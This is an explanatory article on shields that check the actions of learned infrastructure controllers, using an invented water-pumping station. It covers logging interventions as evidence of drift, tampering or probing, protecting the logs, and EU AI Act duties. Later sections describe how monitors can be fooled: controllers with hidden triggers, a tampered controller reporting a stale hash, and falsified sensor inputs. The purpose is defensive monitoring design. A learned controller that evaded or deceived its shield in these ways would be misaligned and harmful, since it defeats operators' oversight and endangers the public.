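# Shield intervention records as a sign of misbehaviour or compromise in learned infrastructure controllers

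## What is a shield, and what happens when it intervenes?

A shield is trusted software that sits between a learned controller and the equipment it runs. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets safe actions through, and replaces or blocks the rest. Engineers also call it a safety filter or a runtime assurance system. The shield can log every replacement, and operators might also use that log to check whether the controller no longer matches the plant or whether somebody has tampered with it. How well the log serves that purpose depends on what makes the shield intervene.

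A learned controller is a control policy produced by training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a reward signal and adjusts its choices to collect more of it. Such controllers appeal to water utilities because pumping can take up to 80 percent of the energy that municipal water systems consume, according to *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025), and policies that learn from data on water use and energy prices often outperform hand-designed ones. The same paper notes that a building's tank also holds its water for fighting fires, so a controller that lets the level run too low can turn a fire or a mains fault into a serious accident. Designers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a fully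 trained policy is not guaranteed to avoid them.

### Three layers

A plant that runs on such a policy therefore has two layers beneath the learned controller, which optimises performance. The first is the shield, which enforces the operating limits on whatever the controller proposes. The second is the safety instrumented system, separate equipment that trips the process at a hard limit. NIST's *Safety Instrumented System*, a glossary entry, describes it as a combination of sensors, logic solvers (the devices that evaluate the readings) and final control elements such as valves, used to bring the process to a safe state. IEEE's *Safety Systems* stresses that this layer works independently of ordinary process control. Each time it has to act is called a demand. Demands should be far rarer than shield interventions, and a demand is evidence of a problem with the shield as well as the controller.

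Only the top layer may be complicated. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain that a shield is easier to verify than a controller that also pursues efficiency, because the shield only has to satisfy safety constraints. They add that engineers need not repeat the verification each time someone retrains the controller.

The split also matters for security, because neural networks typically run on large software frameworks with many third-party libraries, under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, and an intruder could attack any of these. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) puts the network in one virtual machine and the sensing, actuation, safety monitor and backup controller in another, with a small hypervisor keeping the two apart. Taking over the learned controller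 should not by itself give an intruder access to the component that checks it and generates the log.

### One control step

At each control step, sensors measure the state of the plant, x, and the learned controller uses this measurement to propose an action, u. The shield uses x and u to work out where the action could lead, then sends an executed action, u′, to the equipment. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention as any step where u′ differs from u, which makes interventions countable. To count as evidence, a record of an intervention needs to include at least both actions and the state. On all other steps, the shield passes the proposed action through unchanged and, as Könighofer and colleagues note, the controller acts just as it would without a shield.

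What should the safety check test? Asking whether the next state lies within the limits is too weak. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing yet, so it satisfies the constraint, but no amount of braking will save it. A shield has to keep the plant inside a smaller region, the recoverable set: all the states from which some available course of action keeps every limit satisfied from then on. Engineers describe the region with a function h, built so that a state x is recoverable when

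h(x) ≥ 0.

The value of h is a margin. It is large deep inside the set, zero at the edge, and negative outside, where safety can no longer be guaranteed.

Finding h is the hard part. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods. One computes the set in advance on a grid of states, which gets close to the largest possible set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Another plans a short backup trajectory at every step and accepts the proposal only if that trajectory ends in a small region already known to be safe. Both need a model of the plant, and the guarantee is only as good as the model. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield cannot prevent a hazard its model leaves out. Methods that need less computation usually yield a set somewhat smaller than the true one, so a shield built on such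 a set intervenes early, in states from which the plant could still have recovered.

### Switching and correcting

When a proposal fails the check, the shield must substitute something else. The older way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple trusted backup, and a monitor that switches control of the plant between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It is still in use as a design: *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate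 large general-purpose neural networks.

In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor computes the state that the proposed action would produce. If that state is in the recoverable set, the shield applies the proposed action; otherwise, it applies the backup's action. A release condition determines when the learned controller regains control.

Some switching rules, though, don't check the controller's proposal. The Simplex baseline in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses only the state, and switches to the backup once the system comes within a set distance of the edge of its safe region. When a rule does check the proposal, a log entry shows that the controller proposed something the shield could not certify. An entry from a state-only rule shows that the plant was near the edge, possibly because of a disturbance that the controller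 was already correcting.

The alternative to switching leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its action as little as possible. Schoellig and colleagues write this as a small optimisation problem, solved afresh at every step: among the actions that meet the safety condition, pick the u′ that minimises ‖u′ − u‖², the squared distance from the proposal. The condition commonly comes from a control barrier function, which is a function like h with an added rule about how fast the margin may shrink:

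h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state)).

Here α is an increasing function that never exceeds its argument. If α(h) = h, a single step may use up the whole margin. If α(h) = h/2, a step may use up at most half, so the shield starts intervening well before the system reaches the safety boundary.

Correcting an action is gentler on equipment than switching to a different one. A switching shield can chatter at the safety boundary, flipping between two quite different actions, and Hobbs and colleagues mention excessive actuator wear as one result. But correction requires solving an optimisation problem, which can fail. In the experiments in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a correcting filter reduced violations but performed worse than Simplex, and its optimisation problem frequently had no solution, especially near the safety boundary, where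 shields intervene most. The paper attributes this partly to sensitive parameter choices, so the result is better read as a warning about implementation than as evidence against the method. A plant with a correcting shield still needs a defined fallback for steps where no correction exists.

### An illustrative pumping station

The station in this example and its figures are invented. A pump lifts water into a tank with a floor area of 50 m², and a town draws from the tank. A learned controller sets the pump speed once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. The shield keeps the water level between 1.0 m and 4.0 m. A separate level switch, the station's safety instrumented system, cuts power to the pump at 4.5 m.

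The pump delivers 10 m³ a minute at full speed, and flow is proportional to speed. The town never takes less than 2 m³ a minute. The pump's drive can cut speed by at most 20 percentage points a minute, because a sudden stop would send a pressure surge through the pipe. The level follows from a mass balance, changing at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, all divided by floor area. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mass balance as a cross-check on a water-treatment testbed, although its shield vets changes to the plant's computer network, not pump speeds.

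Suppose the level is 3.82 m one night with the pump at 60 percent, and the controller proposes 80 percent because electricity is cheap. The shield must assume the lowest possible outflow, so over the next minute the pump would add 8 m³ while the town took 2 m³, raising the level by 6/50 = 0.12 m to 3.94 m. A check on the next level alone would pass this because it is under the limit. But the pump cannot stop at once. Slowing through 60 and then 40 percent would add another 0.08 m and 0.04 m, for a peak of 4.06 m. The shield intervenes because the proposal leads to a state with h = −0.06 m, where h is 4.0 m minus the highest level the tank would reach under the fastest slowdown.

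| First minute | Executed speed | Level after one minute | Peak level if the pump then slows as fast as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, without a shield | 80% | 3.94 m | 4.06 m |
| Correcting shield | 70% | 3.92 m | 4.00 m |
| Switching shield (backup slows the pump) | 40% | 3.86 m | 3.86 m |

The correcting shield's 70 percent is the highest speed that keeps the peak at the limit when α is set to let one step use the entire margin. If the designers let a step use only half the margin, the highest acceptable speed falls to 57.5 percent. A proposal of 65 percent would pass under the looser setting but trigger an intervention under the tighter one, so the number of logged interventions can rise without any change in the controller.

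One lapse could also fill dozens of entries. If the controller keeps proposing 80 percent while outflow stays at its minimum, the correcting shield allows 70, 50, 30 and then 20 percent in successive minutes and holds the tank at exactly 4.00 m, intervening every minute until something changes. It is more sensible to count intervention episodes, each a run of interventions close together in time. In normal running this station records 3 episodes a day, or one for every 480 decisions.

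The gap between the shield's limit and the trip is small. If the shield were not working, with the pump at full speed and outflow at its lowest, the level would rise from 4.0 m to 4.5 m in just over three minutes.

### Success and evidence

The intervention at 3.82 m did what the station's engineers built the shield to do. It also showed that the controller had proposed a speed that could have carried the tank past its limit. In a similar case from aviation, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked as it should, and its activation was also a sign that the pilot was no longer flying the plane.

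That sign was strong because the designers set the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They measured when test pilots flying towards the ground felt that a recovery had to begin, and set the threshold later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The tank shield has no such gap between normal behaviour and its threshold. A policy that fills the tank whenever power is cheap will sometimes bring the level to 4.0 m while working as intended, so an ordinary day has 3 episodes, and one more entry is little evidence that anything is wrong.

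An entry also doesn't prove that the limit was about to be exceeded. Corsi and colleagues call a shield minimally intervening if it overrides the controller only when some possible disturbance could otherwise push the system out of the region the shield can protect. That disturbance need not occur. If the town had been drawing 5 m³ a minute that night, the level would have peaked at 3.90 m under the 80 percent proposal followed by a prompt slowdown.

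With some newer shields, an entry in the log no longer implies an unsafe proposal. Making the smallest correction now can lead to more corrections later, as the tank pinned at 4.00 m illustrates. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) therefore trains an estimate of the total future correction and lets the filter adjust an action early, even when that action is already admissible. This may well improve control.

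Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing shields by running the same controller behind each one and counting the time steps on which the shield is in control. The shield that acts most often is the most conservative. The count can instead be used as evidence about the controller if the shield stays fixed, because any change in the count must then come from the controller, the plant or the measurements. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with partners in December 2025, already advises infrastructure operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to set safe operating bounds that can expose drift, harmful model changes or security risks. A shield's limits are bounds of that kind, provided that operators record the date whenever they retune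 them.

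## What must be recorded for an intervention to count as evidence?

A log entry with the state, the proposed action and the executed action shows that the shield intervened, but not why. An engineer investigating the cause months later will want to know whether the controller had changed since the previous week, whether the level sensor was accurate, and whether a colleague had tightened the shield that morning. The station has to record these facts at the time because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

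In existing guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to include timestamped inputs and outputs and to identify the AI component separately from ordinary machines and users. An investigator could then distinguish a speed that the controller requested from one that an operator typed in. A shield log needs more fields because the controller and the shield both help determine every action. The table gives a complete record for the intervention at 3.82 m, with invented values where the earlier example gave none.

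| Field | Record from the pumping station | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 02:14:00 UTC, record 412,907 | What happened just before and after? Are any records missing? |
| Measurements and their source | Level 3.82 m (tank sensor); pump speed 60% (drive); outflow 3.0 m³/min (flow meter); electricity price (supplier's feed) | Has the plant or a sensor changed? Would a trusted copy of the controller have made the same proposal? |
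| Proposed action | 80% | How extreme was the request? |
| Executed action | 70% | What did the pump receive? |
| Binding limit | High level, 4.0 m | Do interventions cluster at one limit? |
| Margin | 0.14 m before the step; −0.06 m under the proposal; 0.00 m under the executed action | How close was the plant to the limit, and is it getting closer over time? |
| Operating mode | Learned control, no operator override | Which hours count as exposure? |
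| Controller version | Hash of the controller file | Did anyone retrain, replace or alter the controller? |
| Shield version and parameters | Version 2.3; one step may use the whole margin; assumed minimum outflow 2 m³/min; fastest slowdown 20 points/min | Did the controller change, or only the rule? |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint.

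Engineers can easily store too little in the measurements field, because the shield needs only the level and the pump speed. The controller also read the electricity price, and a replay test will fail unless the log holds every input the controller used and any internal memory it carries between steps. If a policy samples its actions at random, the log must also include the random seed. Otherwise, the replay can only show that 80 percent was a plausible proposal.

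The outflow reading allows a different check. With the pump at 70 percent and the town drawing 3 m³ a minute, the level should rise by 0.08 m to 3.90 m. If the next record shows 3.97 m, the sensor, the flow meter or the pump is at fault, whatever the controller proposed.

The last row of the table may need more detail than a version number. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that calculates a risk for every action in every state. The risk is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield rejects an action whose risk exceeds a threshold. One example in the paper uses a 15-step horizon and a threshold of 0.05. The user also supplies a fallback function to pick the replacement action and a translation function to convert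 raw observations into the coarser states of the shield's model. If that translation rounds the tank level to the nearest 0.1 m, readings of 3.84 m and 3.86 m land in different states, and the shield may accept a proposal in one state but reject the same proposal in the other.

The log should record the risk or margin as well as the verdict. An analyst can then work out which of last month's proposals would have failed under this month's threshold, and compare the two months on roughly equal terms. The comparison is only rough because the tank would have followed a different path after the first changed verdict. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that tighten the threshold when the controller starts approaching unsafe regions and relax it as the controller becomes more proficient, so the log must also include the threshold in force at each step.

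### What the executed action hides

At a level of 3.82 m, a correcting shield reduces proposed speeds of 71, 80 and 100 percent to 70 percent. Without the shield, and with outflow at its minimum, those proposals would have led to peak levels of 4.01, 4.06 and 4.22 m. A reader who has only a log of executed actions can't tell a controller that slightly overshoots from one that requests full speed into a nearly full tank.

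Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. They assume that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, and that the shield moves each unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action, b, on the set's boundary. Every unsafe proposal of the form

u = b + ζn, with ζ > 0,

then ends up at b, where n is any direction pointing squarely out of the set at that point. All these proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward.

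With a single pump, the aliased proposals are all the speeds above the highest safe one. With two pumps, the safe set is a region on a plane, and the aliased proposals for a point on a straight edge form a line at right angles to that edge. At a corner, where two limits meet, n can take a range of directions, and a whole wedge of proposals maps to one executed action. The proposal is hardest to infer from the executed action at a corner, so the binding-limit field should list every limit active at that step.

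Aliasing also affects what the controller learns. If engineers train it behind an external shield, requests for 71 and 100 percent earn the same reward in this state, so training does not favour the lower one. In a simplified quadrotor example, Markgraf and colleagues ran 50 policy updates for one fixed state, and the proposals never entered the safe set. Designers often add a penalty for interventions to counter this. A controller trained without one may routinely request 100 percent, so a 30-point correction is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be for a controller that usually stays within its limits. Analysts should therefore judge the size of a correction against the same controller's history, and the version field should let them look up its training settings.

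Some designers instead build the correction into the policy, as the last layer of the neural network. An external shield with the same limits will then find almost nothing to change, however extreme the request was before that layer corrected it. Operators can ask for the uncorrected value, but only the controller's own software can supply it, so it is weaker evidence than a proposal the shield received directly.

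### Shields that act before the choice

A shield can also restrict the options in advance. Pranger and Könighofer call this a pre-shield, and a shield that replaces actions afterwards a post-shield. In state x, the pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions,

allowed(x) = {u : risk(x, u) ≤ δ},

where δ is the risk threshold, and the controller picks from the list. In practice the list is a mask that strikes out the forbidden options. One attraction, Könighofer and colleagues note, is that the final decision among the safe actions stays with the learning algorithm.

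Masking has a serious drawback for monitoring because the proposed and executed actions are identical at every step, so the intervention count is zero by construction. A sound controller and one that would drain the tank without the mask could leave the same log.

Operators can recover part of the lost information if the policy scores every option before the mask removes any, as many policies do. The station can log the top-scoring option as the proposal and count an intervention whenever the mask removes it. However, a policy trained behind a mask from the start has never tried the forbidden actions, so its scores for them may be little more than guesses.

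The mask is also worth logging, because if it leaves only two of ten pump speeds available, the plant is close to a limit whichever speed the controller proposes. When no action meets the risk threshold, TempestPy's pre-shield allows the least risky ones instead. That event needs its own entry because the executed action still matches the proposal even though its risk is too high to meet the threshold.

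A utility that wants to use the log as evidence therefore has a reason to choose a post-shield for live operation, even if its engineers trained the controller with a mask. They would have to test the change first, because the controller has never run without the mask.

### Counting steps, episodes and quiet hours

Suppose the station's engineers decide that an episode ends after ten minutes without an intervention. Three hypothetical nights show how much the count depends on the unit used.

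| Night | Minutes with an intervention | Unbroken runs | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three brief lapses, hours apart | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chattering on alternate minutes for 40 minutes | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Tank pinned at 4.0 m for two hours | 120 | 1 | 1 |

The nights rank differently in each column. Simple statistical tests on counts assume separate occurrences, and episodes come closest to that. But an episode count gives two hours at the limit the same weight as a one-minute lapse, so the record of each episode should include its duration, largest correction and smallest margin.

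The ten-minute gap is a judgement call, since it has to be longer than the pauses in a bout of chattering but short enough not to merge unrelated events from the same night. Engineers should set it before they look at the data, or they may pick the gap that gives the answer they expected. If they keep the step-by-step records, they can check later whether a different gap would change the conclusion.

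With a switching shield, a single rejected proposal can produce an hour of override if the backup keeps control until the level has fallen to 3.5 m. Most of that hour reflects the release condition. The operating-mode field should therefore distinguish the step at which the shield rejected a proposal from the steps on which the backup was holding control. The log should also keep the learned controller's proposals during that hour, even though the pump isn't following them.

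An intervention count means little without its exposure, such as the hours spent under learned control. The station normally has 3 episodes in 24 hours of learned control, or one every 8 hours. If maintenance staff run the pump on conventional control for 12 hours and 3 episodes still occur in the other 12, the rate has doubled although the daily count is unchanged. For interventions at the upper limit, episodes per filling may be a steadier measure than episodes per operating hour or per day, because the shield can act there only when the tank is nearly full.

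The log must include steps on which the shield did not intervene. These records are needed to calculate the intervention rate, and they also capture near misses, such as a proposed action that passed with 0.02 m to spare. Near misses will often outnumber interventions, and a controller can drift closer to the limit for some time before it crosses. If the log holds only interventions, a week without entries could mean that the controller behaved well, that the shield was bypassed, or that the disk was full. Recording every step removes most of this ambiguity.

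The pumping station can easily store every record. At about 500 bytes each, 1,440 records a day come to 0.7 MB, or roughly 260 MB a year. In power electronics, a controller that acts 1,000 times a second would generate about 43 GB a day at the same record size. Its shield could instead store regular summaries, plus full detail for a few seconds around each intervention or near miss.

### Protecting the log

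The shield should record the learned controller's behaviour, because anyone who altered the controller could also alter records it wrote itself. In the design with separate virtual machines described earlier, the logging software should run on the shield's side. The program that calculates the controller's hash should run there too, because a tampered controller could report its old hash. Even a correct hash covers only the file as loaded and can miss later changes in memory, which is one reason to run replay tests too. Logging must never delay a safety check, so the shield should pass each record to a separate process and continue without waiting.

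The storage should be append-only, meaning that new records can be added but existing ones cannot be edited or deleted. Engineers can easily add protection by including in each record a hash of the previous one, so that an edited record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An intruder who controls the storage could still recalculate every later hash, so the station can send the latest hash to an outside system every hour. Any rewritten history will then fail to match the hash held there.

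CISA and ASD's ACSC advise pushing data out of the plant network through one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, without giving outsiders persistent access to the network. The strictest method is a data diode, a device that physically carries traffic in only one direction. The agencies also warn that centralised operational data can help someone plan a more targeted attack. A shield log contains the plant's limits and the shield's settings, so the utility should restrict who can read the exported copy.

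The utility should also synchronise the shield, the plant's data archive and the network equipment to a common time source, and log the estimated clock error. If the shield logs an intervention at 02:14 and a firewall logs a remote login at 02:13, but the two clocks may differ by two minutes, nobody can tell which came first. The sequence number preserves the order of the shield's own records even when the time signal fails. An intact log can still contain a false measurement if someone interfered with the sensor before the shield read it.

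### What European law requires

The American and Australian guidance is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring in use. The article lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so infrastructure operators must meet these purposes without a prescribed schema.

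A shield log fits that purpose well. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, treats drift detection as one way to carry out the monitoring after sale. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from people not exercising oversight. At a pumping station, that is a good reason to also log who acknowledged an alarm, who changed the operating mode and who retuned the shield.

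It is harder to settle whether the duty applies to a given controller. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the infrastructure category as AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list and would have to come under another provision of the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 exclude systems used solely for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

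It is unclear which of those two rules applies to the learned pump controller. Its job is to save energy, but a failure could drain water that the town needs for fighting fires. The operator might argue that the shield would prevent this, but the amended definition doesn't specify whether to judge the controller's failure with or without its shield, and this station's level switch protects only against overfilling. The shield does have a safety function, but the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a shield made of fixed formulas may fall outside that definition. The logging duty may therefore cover neither component. The European Commission's draft guidelines include practical examples of classification, but these aren't meant to be exhaustive.

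For systems in the infrastructure category, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that this date is fixed and doesn't depend on technical standards being ready. The standards may not be ready by then. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final.

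A high-risk system already in service before the December 2027 date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private water company that installs a controller in 2026 might therefore never face the duty unless it significantly redesigns the system. If a regulator later asks whether years of retraining and retuning amount to such a redesign, the dated controller hashes and shield versions in the log will be among the best evidence.

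## What makes interventions more or less frequent, and can the causes be told apart?

Suppose the pumping station's log shows 9 intervention episodes a day for a week, after months at 3 a day, and the rise is too large to be chance. Somebody may have altered the controller, but a heatwave, a worn pump, a retuned shield or a faulty level sensor could also have raised the count, and each calls for a different response. Engineers can start to tell these causes apart by working out which part of the intervention rate each one affects.

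### The rate is an average over states

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the intervention rate as an average over the states that the plant visits. For a plant with a finite list of states, the definition becomes

rate = Σ d(x) · p(x),

where d(x) is the share of control steps that the plant spends in state x, and p(x) is the chance that the controller's proposal in that state fails the shield's check. The rate can rise because the plant spends more time in risky states, because proposals fail more often in the same states, or both.

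The two can be separated using the station's log. Before the rise, the tank spent 60 minutes a day above 3.8 m, and 2 of the 3 daily episodes began there. During the week in question, it spent 120 minutes a day above 3.8 m, and 8 of the 9 daily episodes began there. Both the time near the limit and the number of episodes per hour spent there doubled, the latter from 2 to 4. Of the 6 additional daily episodes that began above 3.8 m, the extra time alone would have added 2, and the higher hourly rate alone would also have added 2. The remaining 2 arose because the two changes multiply, so they can't be attributed to either change alone.

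This split narrows the search but does not name a cause, because p(x) has several ingredients of its own:

p(x) = Pr[π(x̂) ∉ S(x̂)].

Here x̂ is the measured state, π is the policy, S(x̂) is the set of actions the shield accepts, and ∉ means "is not in". Each possible cause affects a different part of these formulas.

**An altered policy** changes π, so proposals fail more often or less often in the same states. It also changes d(x), since a controller that fills the tank more readily keeps it nearly full for longer. Extra time near the limit therefore doesn't rule out an altered policy.

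**Altered operating conditions** change d(x). In a wet week the town uses less water and the tank stays fuller. The controller's proposals in any given state stay the same, provided that "state" includes all of its inputs. If an analyst sorts the log by tank level alone, a fall in the electricity price will look like a change of policy, because the controller proposes higher speeds at the same level.

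**An altered plant** also acts through d(x), but the shield's decisions can stay the same when they should change. Suppose the pump's drive wears until it can cut speed by only 10 percentage points a minute instead of 20, but the shield still calculates with 20. At 3.82 m, the shield would still allow 70 percent and log a predicted peak of 4.00 m, while the real peak could be 4.12 m.

**An altered shield** changes S(x̂). Tightening it produces more interventions from an unchanged controller, and loosening it produces fewer.

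**False inputs** replace x̂, and the effect depends on which component reads them. If only the controller receives a falsely low level, it commands too much speed, and the shield intervenes more often. If the shield receives the same false level, it approves the excessive speed, and interventions may become rarer while the tank overfills.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which studies robots controlled by large neural networks, points out that a shield changes the executed actions and hence the states the robot visits next. The mix of states therefore depends on the policy, the shield and the surroundings together. At the station, d(x) is likely to change after any change to the shield, even if the weather and the controller stay the same.

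### An experiment with an outdated shield

Stolz and colleagues tested what happens when the plant changes but the shield does not. They simulated a unicycle, which in control research means a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. It had to reach a goal among 10 circular obstacles. The controller chose a forward or braking force and a turning rate, and for each obstacle the shield calculated

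h = distance to the obstacle − m v² / (2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v is its speed towards the obstacle, and F is its maximum braking force. The last term is the distance the vehicle needs to stop. The shield made the smallest correction that kept h from shrinking too fast.

The researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings and kept the best five. They trained one policy with each, for two million steps, on a vehicle with a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. Then they changed the vehicle. They varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the two maximum forces from 0.5 to 3.5. At every setting they ran each policy for 100 episodes under four conditions:

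- The shield kept its old values for mass and force.
- The shield received the new values.
- The shield received the new values, and the policy had a further 200,000 steps of training.
- The shield received the new values, and the researchers retrained the policy from scratch.

The first condition is dangerous. For example, a vehicle moving towards an obstacle at a speed of 2 needs a distance of 1 to stop with its original brakes. If the braking force falls to 0.5, it needs 4, but an outdated shield still reserves only 1.

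With the outdated shield, vehicles collided, mostly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Giving the shield the correct values eliminated the collisions at every setting without changing the policies. With weak brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often because it had to leave more room for stopping, so an operator watching only the intervention count would have seen it rise as the collisions stopped.

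In other settings, with a lighter vehicle or one that could accelerate harder, the intervention rate was higher, but the policies earned similar or higher rewards and reached the goal at least as often. A likely reason is that a more agile vehicle gains speed quickly and so reaches the shield's limits more often on its way to the goal.

Further training helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder but made little difference in many other settings. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task. The simulation also had no noise, and the researchers knew the new mass and forces exactly. A water utility would have to estimate the wear in its pump drive from data, so its corrected shield would still have some error.

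### More interventions do not mean a worse controller

These results are evidence against the rule that a controller with more interventions is a worse one, and so is the comparison of training methods by Markgraf and colleagues. In one of their tasks, a policy controlled a building's battery and heat pump, trading electricity cost against indoor comfort. Without a penalty for interventions, policies averaged 17.2 interventions per episode and a return of −16.1, where higher is better. With a strong penalty, interventions fell to zero and the mean return fell to −23.1. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop in return is uncertain.

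The result was the opposite for a small simulated aircraft, where the strongest penalty cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the mean return from −49.4 to −42.8. The aircraft had to hover near a point in the middle of the safe region, so staying away from the limits also helped it do its task. The pumping station is more like the building, because a controller that never triggered the shield might be passing up cheap electricity.

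The intervention count can also reflect a poor shield. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (2025) compared several learned shields guarding the same controller. One activated its backup policy too often, and 22 percent of its trials ended in a violation, compared with 2 percent for another shield and 46 percent with no shield. The backup policy was trained mainly on states in which the controller was about to enter the unsafe region, so frequent activation made it act in states that were less common in its training. Each shield had only 50 trials, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the two shields is large.

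Two shields can intervene about equally often but differ greatly in how many violations they prevent. In a simulated driving task in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), a shield that adjusted its switching threshold during operation allowed up to 7 times fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, without using the backup significantly more. However, it reached up to 30 percent fewer goals.

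A shield can also fail to intervene when it should. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose shield relies on a learned model of the world. The model's training data never included the car entering one of the hazards. When the model had to predict that event, it predicted that the car would be in a safe spot elsewhere, so the shield would have let the car drive on and the log would have shown no intervention.

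If the shield, the plant and the inputs are unchanged, and analysts compare similar states, a rise in p(x) means that the controller's proposals have changed. That change is not necessarily harmful. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, note that a shift in operating data does not always lead to failure, and they warn that unnecessary flags have caused alarm fatigue with medical monitors.

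### What attacks do to the count

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of intervention frequency under attack. Its simulated attacker nudges a system into a slightly different physical state, from which the learned controller then breaks a safety limit. In an F-16 simulation, random nudges led to a violation in 0.01 percent of trials, compared with 2.6 percent when a search algorithm chose the nudges. In terms of the rate formula, an attacker can concentrate d(x) on dangerous states that ordinary operation almost never reaches.

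The shield in this study had a learned detector, which flagged dangerous states, and a learned backup policy. It prevented between 82.6 and 100 percent of the violations, depending on the system and controller. The researchers then varied how readily the detector flagged a state. With too few interventions, the systems remained vulnerable. More interventions protected a four-legged robot better but worsened its performance, while for the helicopter and the F-16 they improved safety without reducing performance.

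However, too many interventions made a one-legged robot, a humanoid, a pendulum and two platoons of cars unsafe. The backup had learned to rescue the original controller, but not to run the system by itself. This is less of a risk in a plant whose backup is a proven conventional controller, but engineers should still check that the backup can control the plant for long periods.

Later work considers attackers who falsify the plant's measurements without tampering with the plant itself. The shield in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) accepts an action only if it is safe in every state the plant could plausibly be in. A companion design in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) kept a drone out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

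A shield of this kind intervenes more often when sensors disagree. Suppose the pumping station had two level sensors, one reading 3.82 m and the other 3.90 m. The first reading permits a pump speed of up to 70 percent, but the second permits only 55 percent, so the shield applies the lower limit. If the controller proposed 65 percent, the shield would intervene even though the controller had done nothing unusual. The log should hold both readings, or an analyst will look for the cause in the wrong place.

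A controller can perform well even when its inputs are false. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites studies in which controllers that were safe in normal tests broke their safety limits when their observations were falsified, but lost no reward. In the paper's own experiments, training the controller against simulated attacks gave inconsistent protection.

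### Comparing drift, tampering and probing

The table shows how each kind of trouble should appear in a shield log, and which harmless events look similar. The entries are inferred from how each cause works, not from measured frequencies.

| | Drift | Tampering | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Onset** | Gradual, over weeks or months, unless a part fails | A step at one moment, or isolated bursts if the policy has a hidden trigger | Short bursts, often repeated with small variations |
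| **Location in state space** | A broad region where the worn part or new conditions matter | Possibly states in which the controller used to behave well | States near a limit, or rare states that the plant suddenly visits often |
| **Binding limit** | Usually the same limits as before | Possibly a limit that rarely mattered before | One limit approached again and again, or several in turn |
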